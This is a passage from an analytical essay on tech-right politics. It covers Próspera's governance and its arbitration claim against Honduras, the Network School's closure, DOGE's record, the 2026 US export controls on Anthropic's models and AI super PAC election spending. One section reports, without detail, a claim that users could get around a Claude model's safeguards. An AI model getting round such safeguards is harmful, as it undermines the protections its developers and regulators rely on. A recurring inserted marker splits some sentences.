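The company may also gain influence over who the voters are, which would make their votes a weaker check on its power. The charter allows the council to let the service provider decide whom to admit as a resident, and to let either the provider or the company terminate a resident's agreement. Grounds for admission include the ability to pay taxes and fees, and the zone's "social harmony".

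Próspera ZEDE lists seven council members on its official website: the Technical Secretary, four members for the company and two for property owners. It lists nobody for the residents, although the same page describes them as represented. The company's founder, Erick Brimen, is the council's secretary. The council cannot validly meet without him or someone he designates, except at a meeting called solely to choose a secretary.

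Erick Brimen defends the arrangement in *Honduras Próspera*, arguing that the company's seats "anchor long-horizon decisions against short-term political incentives". This is a reasonable argument for a new settlement, because few people would pay for roads and drains if the first hundred arrivals could vote to confiscate them. American developers often control a homeowners' association at first, but they usually hand over control once they have sold most of the houses, whereas Próspera's company would keep its veto however large the city grew.

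Próspera's residents have substantial protections. Their agreements include a bill of rights covering speech, religion, privacy and due process. Employers must pay at least 10% above the national minimum wage and contribute to workers' benefit accounts. Honduran citizens in the zone keep their vote in national elections. The company has also published more than 4,000 pages of rules, so it is hard to accuse it of hiding the law. All of this distinguishes Próspera from Yarvin's *Patchwork*, where residents have no vote and no outside authority can overrule the owners.

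Próspera tells prospective residents that the zone is "not a private, for-profit city" but a public body with a private partner. In its pleading, the company calls its main business "governance as a service," which it says it provides for profit. Both descriptions are legally accurate, but the charter gives the private partner a veto over the public body. By the test of conduct, Próspera does well on information but badly on voice, because its founding document restricts what residents can decide.

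### The village next door

Crawfish Rock, a village of English-speaking Afro-descendants, lies beside Próspera. Its residents never moved to the zone, but they have the most reason to object to it. The law allowed Honduras to expropriate land for a zone's expansion, and many villagers feared losing their homes. Próspera ZEDE says it will refuse any land taken by compulsion. The promise may well be sincere, but the villagers had no vote on the council that made it.

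Próspera's *Statements on Key Issues* says the company told the municipality and the press of its plans in late 2019, received welcoming letters from the mayor and the governor, and then held a meeting in the village of Crawfish Rock, which welcomed the project. In the arbitration, however, the company said the zone had legally existed since December 2017. The villagers could therefore respond only after others had made the decision, and the company points out that the law did not require it to consult them.

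Village opinion seems to have been divided. In its pleading, the company claims that 40% of Crawfish Rock depends on Próspera, and lists running water, English classes and school transport among its contributions. It also quotes grateful workers, whom it selected. *A Crypto Libertarian Paradise Just Lost An Existential Battle With Honduras* reports opposing views from two local leaders after Congress repealed the law. Luisa Connor, who led the village council, said she could now "sleep freely". Venessa Cárdenas said she would accept an ordinary development whose owners paid tax, got permits and obeyed Honduran law "like everybody else".

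### Repeal and the price of repeal

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in late 2021 after promising to abolish the zones. Congress repealed the ZEDE law in April 2022 but never completed the second vote needed to remove the zones from the constitution. In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the system had been unconstitutional from the beginning, an unprecedented step that put ten years of contracts in doubt.

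The company argues that Castro's allies had stacked the court that issued the 2024 ruling. The complaint may be justified, but the court that originally approved the zones had also been stacked, so the same objection applies to that approval.

The company also cites a poll in which only 3% of Castro's voters gave the zones as a principal reason for their vote. This proves very little, because people choose a president for many reasons and hardly any single promise would do well in such a poll. Castro announced the policy before the election, won, and carried it out, which is how voice is supposed to work in a democracy.

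By then the company had asked for arbitration at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the part of the World Bank Group that handles claims by foreign investors against states. The ZEDE law guaranteed investors at least ten years of unchanged rules after any repeal. Honduras then signed a treaty with Kuwait that guaranteed 50 years. The ZEDE law and a trade agreement with the United States both contain most-favoured-nation clauses, which guarantee investors treatment as good as investors from any other country receive. The company argues that these clauses entitle it to the 50 years in the Kuwaiti treaty.

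The 50-year guarantee lasts longer than twelve Honduran presidential terms. States often bind future governments, for instance by borrowing, and few would lend to a government that could cancel its debts after each election. But a loan commits a country to pay a known sum, while this guarantee covers who may make law on Honduran territory. Voters who want that power back may have to compensate the company for profits it never earned.

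The company's claim has fallen since Reuters' *Honduras moves to exit World Bank arbitration body* (2024) put it at close to $10.8 billion. Some critics still use that figure, as IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) does. In its October 2025 pleading, the company asked for either its rights back or $1.63 billion, plus $1 million for harassment. Mealey's *Island City Investors Want Honduras To ‘See Reason’ Or Pay $1.63 Billion* (2026) confirms the lower figure. The company's experts estimated that the business would have been worth $1.69 billion without the repeal, then subtracted the $63.7 million they think it is worth now. The claim is about ten times the $166 million the company says it had raised.

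Even Próspera's reduced claim equals roughly a quarter of a year's public spending in Honduras, and the country would have no right of appeal. Inside Climate News' *In Honduras, Libertarians and Legal Claims Threaten to Bankrupt a Nation* counts 15 such cases and says that four of them together sought up to $12.3 billion, nearly twice the government's spending in 2022. That total included Próspera's old figure. With the new one, it falls to about $3 billion.

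Honduras left ICSID in 2024, but this did not end a case the company had already filed. Castro's successor, Nasry Asfura, reversed the decision. ICSID (2026) announced that he signed its convention on 6 March, and Mason (2026), in *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court*, dates the renewed membership to 16 August. Rights Action's *Peter Thiel Is Unleashing a Neocolonial Billionaire Fantasy in Honduras* (2026) reproduces a protest by 55 civil society groups, which called the return a threat to national sovereignty.

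On 7 January 2026, in the last weeks of Castro's presidency, Honduras asked the arbitration tribunal to rule, before hearing the main dispute, on several objections, including that Próspera had not been established in accordance with Honduran law. The tribunal refused in ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), dated 19 March, because the objections were too closely tied to the facts of the main dispute. It will hear the two together.

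*Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) reports that the special zones, which include Próspera, "remain legally void" even after Honduras's return to ICSID. Yet Próspera acknowledged in its pleading that Honduras had never forced it to stop operating. The company warns on its website that the ruling has increased the risk of expropriation and violence.

### The Network School

Srinivasan's own experiment, the Network School, was much smaller. He opened it in 2024 in Forest City, a largely empty development in the Malaysian state of Johor, near Singapore. Members paid to live and study there with others interested in technology and start-up societies. The school claimed no power to make law, and members could leave whenever they liked.

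In July 2026 social media users alleged that the school had helped Israelis enter Malaysia, which has no diplomatic relations with Israel. The chief minister of Johor said the authorities had revoked its licence after an investigation into immigration violations, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia revokes licence of Network School in Forest City* (2026). The city council instead cited inspectors' findings that the operator was using one unit without a licence and another for unapproved business, according to The Straits Times' *Network School in Forest City ordered to cease operations* (2026). The council announced the closure on 21 July, effective the next day. On 22 July a reporter found the school's signs gone or covered, according to The Straits Times' *Network School premises in Johor’s Forest City closed* (2026).

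The licensing breaches may have been real, but the timing suggests that public anger prompted the inspections. If so, the worst treatment in this episode came from the state. In the same month, Reuters and Fortune reported that the school had signed an agreement with Kazakhstan. International election observers have never judged a Kazakh national election fully democratic. Srinivasan's community had changed host countries without gaining any sovereignty, and it now depends on a government that Kazakh citizens can hardly remove.

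### Starbase, freedom cities and Argentina

Starbase, the Texas town around SpaceX's launch site, has ordinary elections. In May 2025 its residents voted 212 to 6 to become a city. Most of the voters worked for SpaceX or were related to someone who did, and the new mayor, a SpaceX vice-president, ran unopposed. Every resident has one vote and Texas law applies, so Starbase is not authoritarian in doctrine. But a resident who opposes the mayor may also be opposing a senior manager at work, and often the landlord too, which is the kind of problem Elizabeth Anderson describes in *Private Government*. SpaceX also supported bills to transfer weekday control over closures of the nearby public beach from the county, whose officials answer to hundreds of thousands of people, to the new city, whose officials answer to a few hundred.

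"Freedom cities" remain a proposal. In 2023 Trump suggested that the federal government hold a contest to build up to ten new cities on federal land. In March 2025 Wired reported that people connected with Próspera were lobbying for cities where companies could run drug trials or build nuclear reactors without the usual federal approval. Whether such a city would be authoritarian depends on details that its supporters have left vague, above all who would elect its government. If residents could vote to tighten the drug rules, the government would be accountable to them, even if looser rules proved unwise.

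Argentina offers investors legal stability without creating a private city. Under President Javier Milei, Congress passed a package in 2024 that protects large projects, generally those above $200 million, from changes to tax, customs and currency rules for thirty years. Investors can take disputes to international arbitration. Thiel has met Milei and admires him, but no evidence shows that Thiel drafted the package. An elected legislature debated and approved it in public, so it is hard to fault how it was passed. But like the Honduran guarantee, it limits what later governments can change, and Argentina will hold seven more presidential elections before the first of these protections expires.

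### Consent, competition and growth

Defenders of private cities reply that nobody has to live in one. A foreign entrepreneur who signs Próspera's agreement but keeps a passport and has savings elsewhere can leave within a day, and it would be silly to call that person oppressed. The argument is weaker for someone born in the zone, or for a worker whose job, home and children's school are all there. It doesn't apply at all to the people of Crawfish Rock, or to the Hondurans whose taxes would pay an arbitration award.

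Defenders also expect competition to improve government, because a zone that treats people badly will lose them to a better one, and national governments may improve their own laws to keep up. That requires several real alternatives, and Honduras had only a few zones. Good Authority reports that Ciudad Morazán, which planned homes for 9,000 working-class and middle-class people, had 200 residents in 2023. Próspera's charter also lets it consider a newcomer's ability to pay, a weakness it shares with Yarvin's scheme. This gives the poorest Hondurans the least bargaining power, even though they would benefit most from better government.

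Supporters who argue from growth point to Shenzhen and Dubai, as Astral Codex Ten notes, and both became rich very quickly after adopting special rules. But these are the famous successes among thousands of zones, and governments created and controlled them, so they offer little evidence of how a company would rule. They do show that people can prosper without a voice in government, since neither gave its residents a free vote on who governed them, but critics never denied that.

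In "The Tech Right Is Over", published in September 2026, Mike Brock argues that exit still depends on states, and the record supports him. When Honduras changed its laws, Próspera's investors relied on a trade treaty and a tribunal linked to the World Bank, the kind of international authority that Thiel warns against in his lectures. Srinivasan needed a licence from a city council. This dependence gives governments a check on these projects, but it also gives the founders a reason to seek friendly officials and to secure guarantees that will last after those officials leave office.

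## What tech-right figures and their allies did in government

Unlike Srinivasan, who had to ask governments for permission, other members of the tech right joined the US government. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed the order that created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), and Elon Musk became its public face. Critics can now judge how Musk and his allies used public power, but they should blame them only for their own decisions. Officials outside the tech right were responsible for many of the administration's most coercive acts, some of which targeted technology companies.

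### DOGE's powers

Trump created DOGE by renaming the US Digital Service, a White House technology team dating from 2014, and setting up a temporary organisation inside it that would expire on 4 July 2026. Despite its name, DOGE was never a department, since only Congress can create one. Every agency had to form a DOGE team of at least four people and, as far as the law allowed, give DOGE access to its unclassified records and computer systems.

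Musk worked as a "special government employee", a status for outside advisers who serve up to 130 days a year without Senate confirmation. When opponents challenged his authority in February 2025, a White House official swore in court that Musk was only an adviser and could not make decisions. About two weeks later, Trump told Congress that Musk headed DOGE. Because of these conflicting accounts, people who had lost a job or a grant could not tell whose decision to contest.

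DOGE staff soon asked for some of the government's most sensitive data. A federal judge in New York barred them from the Treasury's payment systems, then gave access to a few who had completed training and vetting. A judge in Maryland blocked their access to Social Security records, which cover nearly every American, but the Supreme Court lifted that order in June 2025.

In January 2026 the Justice Department told the Maryland court that a DOGE member at the Social Security Administration had signed an agreement with a political group. The group wanted to examine voter rolls for evidence that would overturn election results in some states. The department had not found that any data reached the group. The agreement illustrates why the judge had been reluctant to give the team access, though one employee's conduct does not show what DOGE's leaders wanted.

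### Dismissals and the courts

In late January 2025 the government's personnel office offered most federal workers several months of paid leave if they agreed to resign. Agencies then dismissed thousands of recent hires, and DOGE dismantled most of USAID, the foreign aid agency, which Congress had established by law.

Counts of the federal jobs lost vary widely. *Zero savings and 300,000 lost jobs later, DOGE is officially dead* (Gruenberg, 2026), published in the left-wing People's World, gives the highest figure, 300,000. *Over 50K federal employees and their $2B in salaries eliminated under Trump* (Christenson, 2026), a New York Post report, cites the spending watchdog OpenTheBooks, which found that the workforce fell by 53,712, or 3.6%, from 1,506,603 in 2024 to 1,452,891 in 2025. That count excludes the Pentagon and the Postal Service, which accounts for some of the difference.

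Judges often found that the government had probably broken the law, but their rulings rarely restored what it had ended. In March 2025 one judge held that Musk had probably violated the Constitution by closing USAID's headquarters, because he had used the powers of a senior officer without a proper appointment. An appeals court suspended the ruling ten days later. Another judge ordered six agencies to rehire about 16,000 recent recruits, but the Supreme Court suspended that order in April. In September the judge who had ordered the rehiring ruled that the personnel office had unlawfully directed the dismissals, but he did not order the agencies to rehire the workers.

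The administration mostly appealed rulings it disliked, as governments normally do. But The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that plaintiffs or judges had accused officials of defying court orders in about a third of the more than 160 cases the administration had lost at some stage. Many of those cases concerned immigration or other matters outside DOGE's work, so they are stronger evidence about Trump's government than about Musk's team.

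### Savings and secrecy

Before the 2024 election, Musk said he could cut at least $2 trillion from federal spending. According to *DOGE WALL OF RECEIPTS* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), DOGE eventually claimed on its website to have saved $110 billion from cancelled contracts, grants and leases. GAO found that figure unreliable. DOGE had not followed its own stated method for most of the contract savings, and auditors could not verify how it had calculated 96% of the grant savings. DOGE also claimed $1.7 billion in savings from a military health contract that nobody had cancelled or reduced. Of the 264 leases it listed, 108 were already on their way to termination when DOGE began.

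The departures also cost money. Jeyaretnam (2026) reports in *Thanks to DOGE, Federal Employees Got Paid Billions to Not Work* that GAO calculated the government spent $6.7 billion in 2025 on paid leave for workers who had agreed to go. OpenTheBooks put the fall in the federal payroll at $1.86 billion. Comparing these figures is a little unfair to DOGE, because the leave payments end while lower payrolls can continue to save money.

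Withholding information from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), may be authoritarian, though wasteful cost-cutting is not. DOGE did not answer GAO's requests for information or interviews. *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that agencies also refused to hand over information, and that GAO could not confirm that every DOGE employee had taken the required steps to avoid conflicts of interest. Such conflicts were a serious concern because Musk's companies held federal contracts and were subject to federal regulation.

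DOGE had largely stopped operating by late 2025, months before it formally ended on 4 July 2026 (Williams, *DOGE's official July 4 expiration date leaves a lasting legacy*, 2026). The White House budget office said there would be no closing report on savings or job cuts (WTOP News, *DOGE won't get a closing report detailing savings or workforce cuts*, 2026).

This record fits Glasius's definition of an authoritarian practice fairly well, because officials with power over millions of people repeatedly kept information from those people's representatives. Musk shares responsibility for how DOGE operated in its first months, when he claimed it was as transparent as possible. He left at the end of May 2025, so the officials who remained are responsible for refusing the auditors in 2026.

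### The likeness to Yarvin's plan

In a 2012 talk Yarvin proposed to "retire all government employees", which he shortened to RAGE, and told Americans to get over their fear of dictators. He expanded the plan in 2022. DOGE resembled it in some ways, but the differences are large:

| | Yarvin's plan | DOGE and the administration |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Remove everyone | Cut 3.6% of staff in 2025, outside the Pentagon and Postal Service |
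| Leader | A chief executive with full power | A temporary adviser who left after four months |
| Courts | Govern without interference from them | Appealed and often won, but faced accusations of defying orders |
| Congress | Govern without interference from it | Dismantled USAID first, then asked Congress to cancel some of its funding |
| Afterwards | Build a new state | Kept most of the old agencies and let DOGE expire |

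DOGE most closely resembled Yarvin's proposals in its method. Yarvin thought a new ruler should act before the bureaucracy could organise against him, and DOGE moved faster than the courts. Closing an agency that Congress had established, without asking Congress first, also resembles Yarvin's idea of government by one executive.

But Musk had already used this method at Twitter, which he bought in October 2022. In early November he laid off about half of the staff, and less than two weeks later he sent the rest an email headed "A Fork in the Road", asking them to commit to harder work or leave. The personnel office used almost the same heading for its offer to federal workers in January 2025. Trump had also tried to make civil servants easier to dismiss in October 2020, long before Musk joined him. DOGE policymakers may well have read Yarvin, as one of its advisers said, but Musk did not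 need Yarvin's ideas to plan mass dismissals.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The administration's treatment of AI companies in 2026 began with a contract dispute and had little to do with Yarvin. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

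The Pentagon had a reasonable argument that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the army may carry out, because voters choose the government that commands the army and nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If the department had cancelled the contract and found another supplier, there would have been little to object to.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which could force military contractors to stop using the company's products. The government normally reserves that designation for companies tied to foreign adversaries. A senior official had told reporters in February that the department would make Anthropic "pay a price". The EFF, a digital rights group, calls the sanctions unconstitutional retaliation for a public refusal and says they would have cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars. A court issued a preliminary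 injunction that stopped the sanctions from taking effect.

Punishing a company for its public position comes close to disabling its voice. Hegseth, a former television host, is not a tech-right figure, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, came from the tech industry, where he was an Uber executive.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would show their most capable models to the government up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out compulsory licensing. He had delayed an earlier version because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

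Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public a week later. According to the Politico report *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), Amazon head Andy Jassy told the White House on 11 June that users could get around the model's safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said Jassy was answering a request for feedback. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and national cyber director Sean Cairncross met on 12 June, and officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw the model.

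That evening the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not tell which customers were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), Anthropic said the letter did not specify the danger. The company had seen a demonstration that revealed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

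The legal basis was weak. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls those rules a strained fit, because a model's future answers do not exist yet, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access is not a release. The Biden administration had written a specific control for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but Trump's officials rescinded it in May 2025.

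Both models were back by 1 July, after a shutdown of nineteen days by Tech Policy Press's count. In the meantime, OpenAI had limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not believe this kind of process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

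Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system. No statute requires a company to get permission, but every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a president could secretly give early access to one party's campaign committee and deny it to the other's. It offers no evidence that this has happened and concedes that another administration might have acted the same way against Mythos.

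People who usually disagree with Conner have reached the same conclusion about licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, calls the June order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Fortune (2026) wrote that the system remained "essentially a licensing regime" even after Commerce lifted the controls.

The government finished the framework in early August and decided not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Leaked terms reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) would limit access to a model during the 30-day review, require detailed logs of who used it, and spread the review across several offices. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), on the legal site Lawfare, that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered,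 who could read it, or whether companies could share models with foreign governments.

Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing a way around a model's safeguards would help attackers, but that does not justify hiding the criteria officials use to decide who may release a product. Semafor's more innocent explanation is that the government has not yet worked out proper tests and so has little to hide. This is plausible, but it would mean officials were holding up products without a settled standard for judging them.

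A bipartisan group of House members had to write and ask the administration why it had restricted Anthropic and whether rival companies should expect the same, Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post. By the test of conduct, the release controls are worse than most of what critics have found in accelerationist writing, and they are also what accelerationists say they oppose.

### Who kept to their principles

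David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser and now co-chaired his science council, defended the controls. ANI reports that he called the demand a "reasonable safety request" and said the government had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency for warning of Mythos's hacking abilities and then dismissing a way around Fable's safeguards as minor.

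He has a point about Anthropic, although the company could reasonably believe that a model is dangerous and that this particular flaw is trivial. His own position changed more. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to win regulations that would suit it. Eight months later he defended removing a product from the market over a danger the government had not publicly explained. He would almost certainly have called that an abuse of power if a Democratic president had done it.

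Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz explained their support for Trump in a July 2024 podcast, which Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) quotes. Horowitz said that government should regulate when "things start happening that do need regulation", and he compared acting earlier to banning cars because someone might build one that nobody could control. Reviewing every powerful model before release is the kind of preemptive control he ridiculed, although a defender could say the June action met his standard because officials were responding to a reported flaw in a released model.

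Andreessen's response in June is hard to assess. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, describes an ironic post in which he imagined AI regulators banning horse-drawn carriages, but says he drew no single conclusion. The post does not read like support for the controls. Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (2026) accuses pro-Trump investors of defending the shutdown or staying "conspicuously quiet". The charge fits Sacks, but silence is weaker evidence, because people may stay quiet for other reasons, such as fear that their own companies will be next.

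Libertarian opponents of regulation were much more consistent. The day after the order, the Cato Institute (2026) objected that such opacity conflicts with the rule of law and that nobody could have foreseen the restrictions. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a newsletter essay, argues that the United States may be heading for something worse than drug-style licensing. These writers criticised a Republican government for harming a company that many on the right dislike, which is good evidence that they meant what they said about state power.

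Before the events of June, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank that opposed regulation, had warned that a regulatory choke point would "inevitably become a tool of political power" for a later administration. That reasonably describes what happened, except that officials used an existing export law and did not need a new AI regulator. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would have made the action harder, so the episode supports clear rules at least as much as it supports having none.

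Safety advocates did not welcome the move either, even though the government had restricted a powerful model on safety grounds. Transformer takes AI risk seriously, but its article *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the restriction the "worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after release. It adds that nobody could tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

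### Investors inside the government, and an investigation

Former partners of Andreessen's firm have held important posts under Trump. Johnston (2026), writing for a group critical of the AI industry, complains about this in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*. Sriram Krishnan became a White House adviser on AI, and Scott Kupor took over the federal personnel office in July 2025, after the first wave of dismissals. The firm has also pushed for federal preemption of state AI laws. Its former partners almost certainly had influence, but they did not prevent the June order, which some observers saw as a defeat for Sacks and the accelerationists.

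Bloomberg reported in August 2026 that the Justice Department was investigating Andreessen Horowitz under a 1914 antitrust statute, according to Stan's *Andreessen Horowitz DOJ probe* (2026). The statute restricts the sharing of directors between competing companies, and it can apply when two partners of one investment firm sit on the boards of rival companies. According to CFi.CN's *a16z因董事交叉任职遭美司法部反垄断调查* (2026), a Chinese financial report, Horowitz is a director of the data company Databricks, and his partner Martin Casado is a director of Fivetran, which also handles data. The inquiry had lasted nearly a year without a decision.

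The investigation is evidence that the firm does not completely control the administration, since a firm that did would presumably have ended it. It is still compatible with a great deal of influence, because little is at stake. Companies usually settle such cases by having a director resign, and the department had already approved Fivetran's purchase of another company on whose board Casado sat. The same question has come up elsewhere in venture capital. Garfinkle (2026), in *The $17 billion DoorDash-Instacart deal puts a spotlight on a16z*, reports that partners of Sequoia Capital sit on the boards of both delivery companies.

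### Populists against the tech right

Part of Trump's movement openly opposes the technologists, which is the strongest evidence against the idea that they share a single project. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, called Musk "truly evil" in January 2025 and promised to drive him out of Trump's circle. They had quarrelled over H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Musk wanted to keep the visas, while Bannon thought they took jobs from Americans. In September 2025 Trump sided more with Bannon and imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications.

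Bannon has also campaigned against the AI companies on his podcast. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Many AI safety advocates signed the same statement. The populist case also has an audience elsewhere on the right. *After fierce debate, Trump opts for federal controls in AI development*, published by the conservative outlet The Blaze, presents the June order as government stepping in to protect the public from companies that had faced very little regulation.

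This split is evidence against a common plan, but it does not separate authoritarians from supporters of democracy. Bannon wants strict limits on AI companies, yet he supported Trump's effort to overturn the 2020 election and later went to prison for defying a subpoena from the congressional committee investigating the attack on the Capitol.

Trump belongs to neither camp on economic policy. In August 2025 he demanded the resignation of the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel. Two weeks later the government took a stake of about 10% in the company in exchange for roughly $9 billion, most of which it had already promised as grants. Trump said he wanted many more such deals. Andreessen's manifesto lists statism and central planning among its enemies, and Trump's government does much of both when it takes shares in companies and its officials decide when companies may release products. The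 accelerationists who supported Trump helped to elect that government, but they did not design these policies, and some of their companies may be subject to them.

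## Election spending and the fight over state AI laws

Trump's officials restricted AI models without asking Congress, but only legislators can write rules that outlast an administration. In 2026 AI companies and investors spent heavily to influence which legislators were elected. Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants tighter limits on money in politics, argues in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that a handful of donors with an obvious interest in the outcome are drowning out ordinary Americans. It says the law that lets corporations and billionaires spend without limit has turned American democracy into "a plutocracy". If so, the industry can escape regulation even if the public wants it.

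### Leading the Future and its model

Leading the Future is the largest network of AI super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given it $25 million by the election. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the biggest donors. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* names another donor, Joe Lonsdale, the Palantir co-founder who defended Thiel's lectures.

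The network wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. When the network launched, Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen's firm, said the wrong policies would risk "ceding the future of AI", and America's security with it, according to Fortune (2025).

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024, with Andreessen's firm among its largest donors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake built up a huge fund, spent it against candidates who favoured tough regulation, and rewarded friendly candidates in both parties. Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for stricter financial rules, puts Fairshake's 2024 spending at $131 million across 71 congressional races. The money passes through a separate affiliate for each party and goes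 mostly into the primary of whichever party is likely to win the seat. Often the favoured candidate would have won anyway, so the spending makes more sense as a way to earn the goodwill of future members of Congress than as a way to change who gets elected.

Spending to defeat one candidate also warns the others. After Fairshake helped defeat the Ohio senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, Brian Armstrong of the crypto exchange Coinbase boasted that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career" (White 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, said the AI super PACs' strategies are also partly about "sending a signal to other politicians" (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). This deterrence is the part of the model that should worry supporters of democracy most, because election results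 don't show when a legislator quietly drops a bill to avoid an attack.

The ads often have little to do with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat. Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA". Another ad praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Voters could not learn from either line what the sponsor wanted from Congress. They could look up the donors, but few people do so before forming an opinion of an ad.

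AI money went to both sides of the fight. Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards and also has an arm for each party. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, according to WYSU (2026), though Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the use of the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million himself. By late June, groups on the safety side had spent nearly $28 million and Leading the Future's side $22 million, by the count Rogelberg cites, so an objection to AI money in itself would apply to both. The two networks also disagree less than their advertising suggests. A news story that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted says both support some guardrails and overlap on protecting children online.

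### The Bores race

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Bores ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future made him its top target, and the other side responded by spending more than twice as much. He lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote.

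Published totals for the race range from about $21 million to $27 million, mainly because reporters counted spending by different groups. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* recorded much less in a snapshot from before the vote, which shows that much of the money arrived late.

| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | Groups counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, before the vote | $5.5 million | $4.2 million | All AI super PACs |
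| NOTUS | About $13 million | About $8 million | Public First and Leading the Future |
| Sledge | $21.3 million for and against together | | Public First and Leading the Future |
| Stan | About $15 million | More than $8.1 million | Public First and Leading the Future |
| Rogelberg | $19 million | $8 million | Leading the Future and every pro-safety super PAC |

The sources agree that roughly $8 million was spent against Bores. The gap between the $21 million and $27 million figures is mostly money from safety groups outside Public First, two of which Transformer lists as You Can Push Back and Dream NYC. Subtracting Leading the Future's $8.1 million from Sledge's total leaves about $13.2 million for Public First. Stan's figure is $15 million, which probably includes some money from Public First's allies.

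Bores's defeat was hardly a victory for the AI industry, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. The former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to help him, but Bloomberg's fortune did not come from AI.

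Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that supports AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is not neutral, and $19 million of advertising supporting Bores must also have helped. But Leading the Future did not celebrate his loss, which suggests it did not believe it had made an example of him.

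Before the vote, Molly White, a technology writer who tracks this spending, told Michigan Public that one junior congressman would have little effect on AI law and that the message to other candidates mattered more. The campaign seems to have failed as a warning. It made its target nationally known, and the seat went to someone who had pledged to pursue the same AI agenda. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican whom the White House had pressed earlier in the year to drop an AI transparency bill, won his state Senate race after attacking AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money. Neither case rules out deterrence, since politicians who were deterred would not have run on the issue at all, but politicians are less likely to be deterred when they can see others withstand the pressure.

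### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to White's tracker, which Stan cites. That is less than 1% of the more than $10 billion that forecasters expected all midterm political advertising to cost.

The networks became much more cautious after New York. A few days before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats. Among close races, it spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the spending for Graham at $4.8 million, while White puts it at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost, as did most of the other Republicans whom either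 AI network had backed in the closest races.

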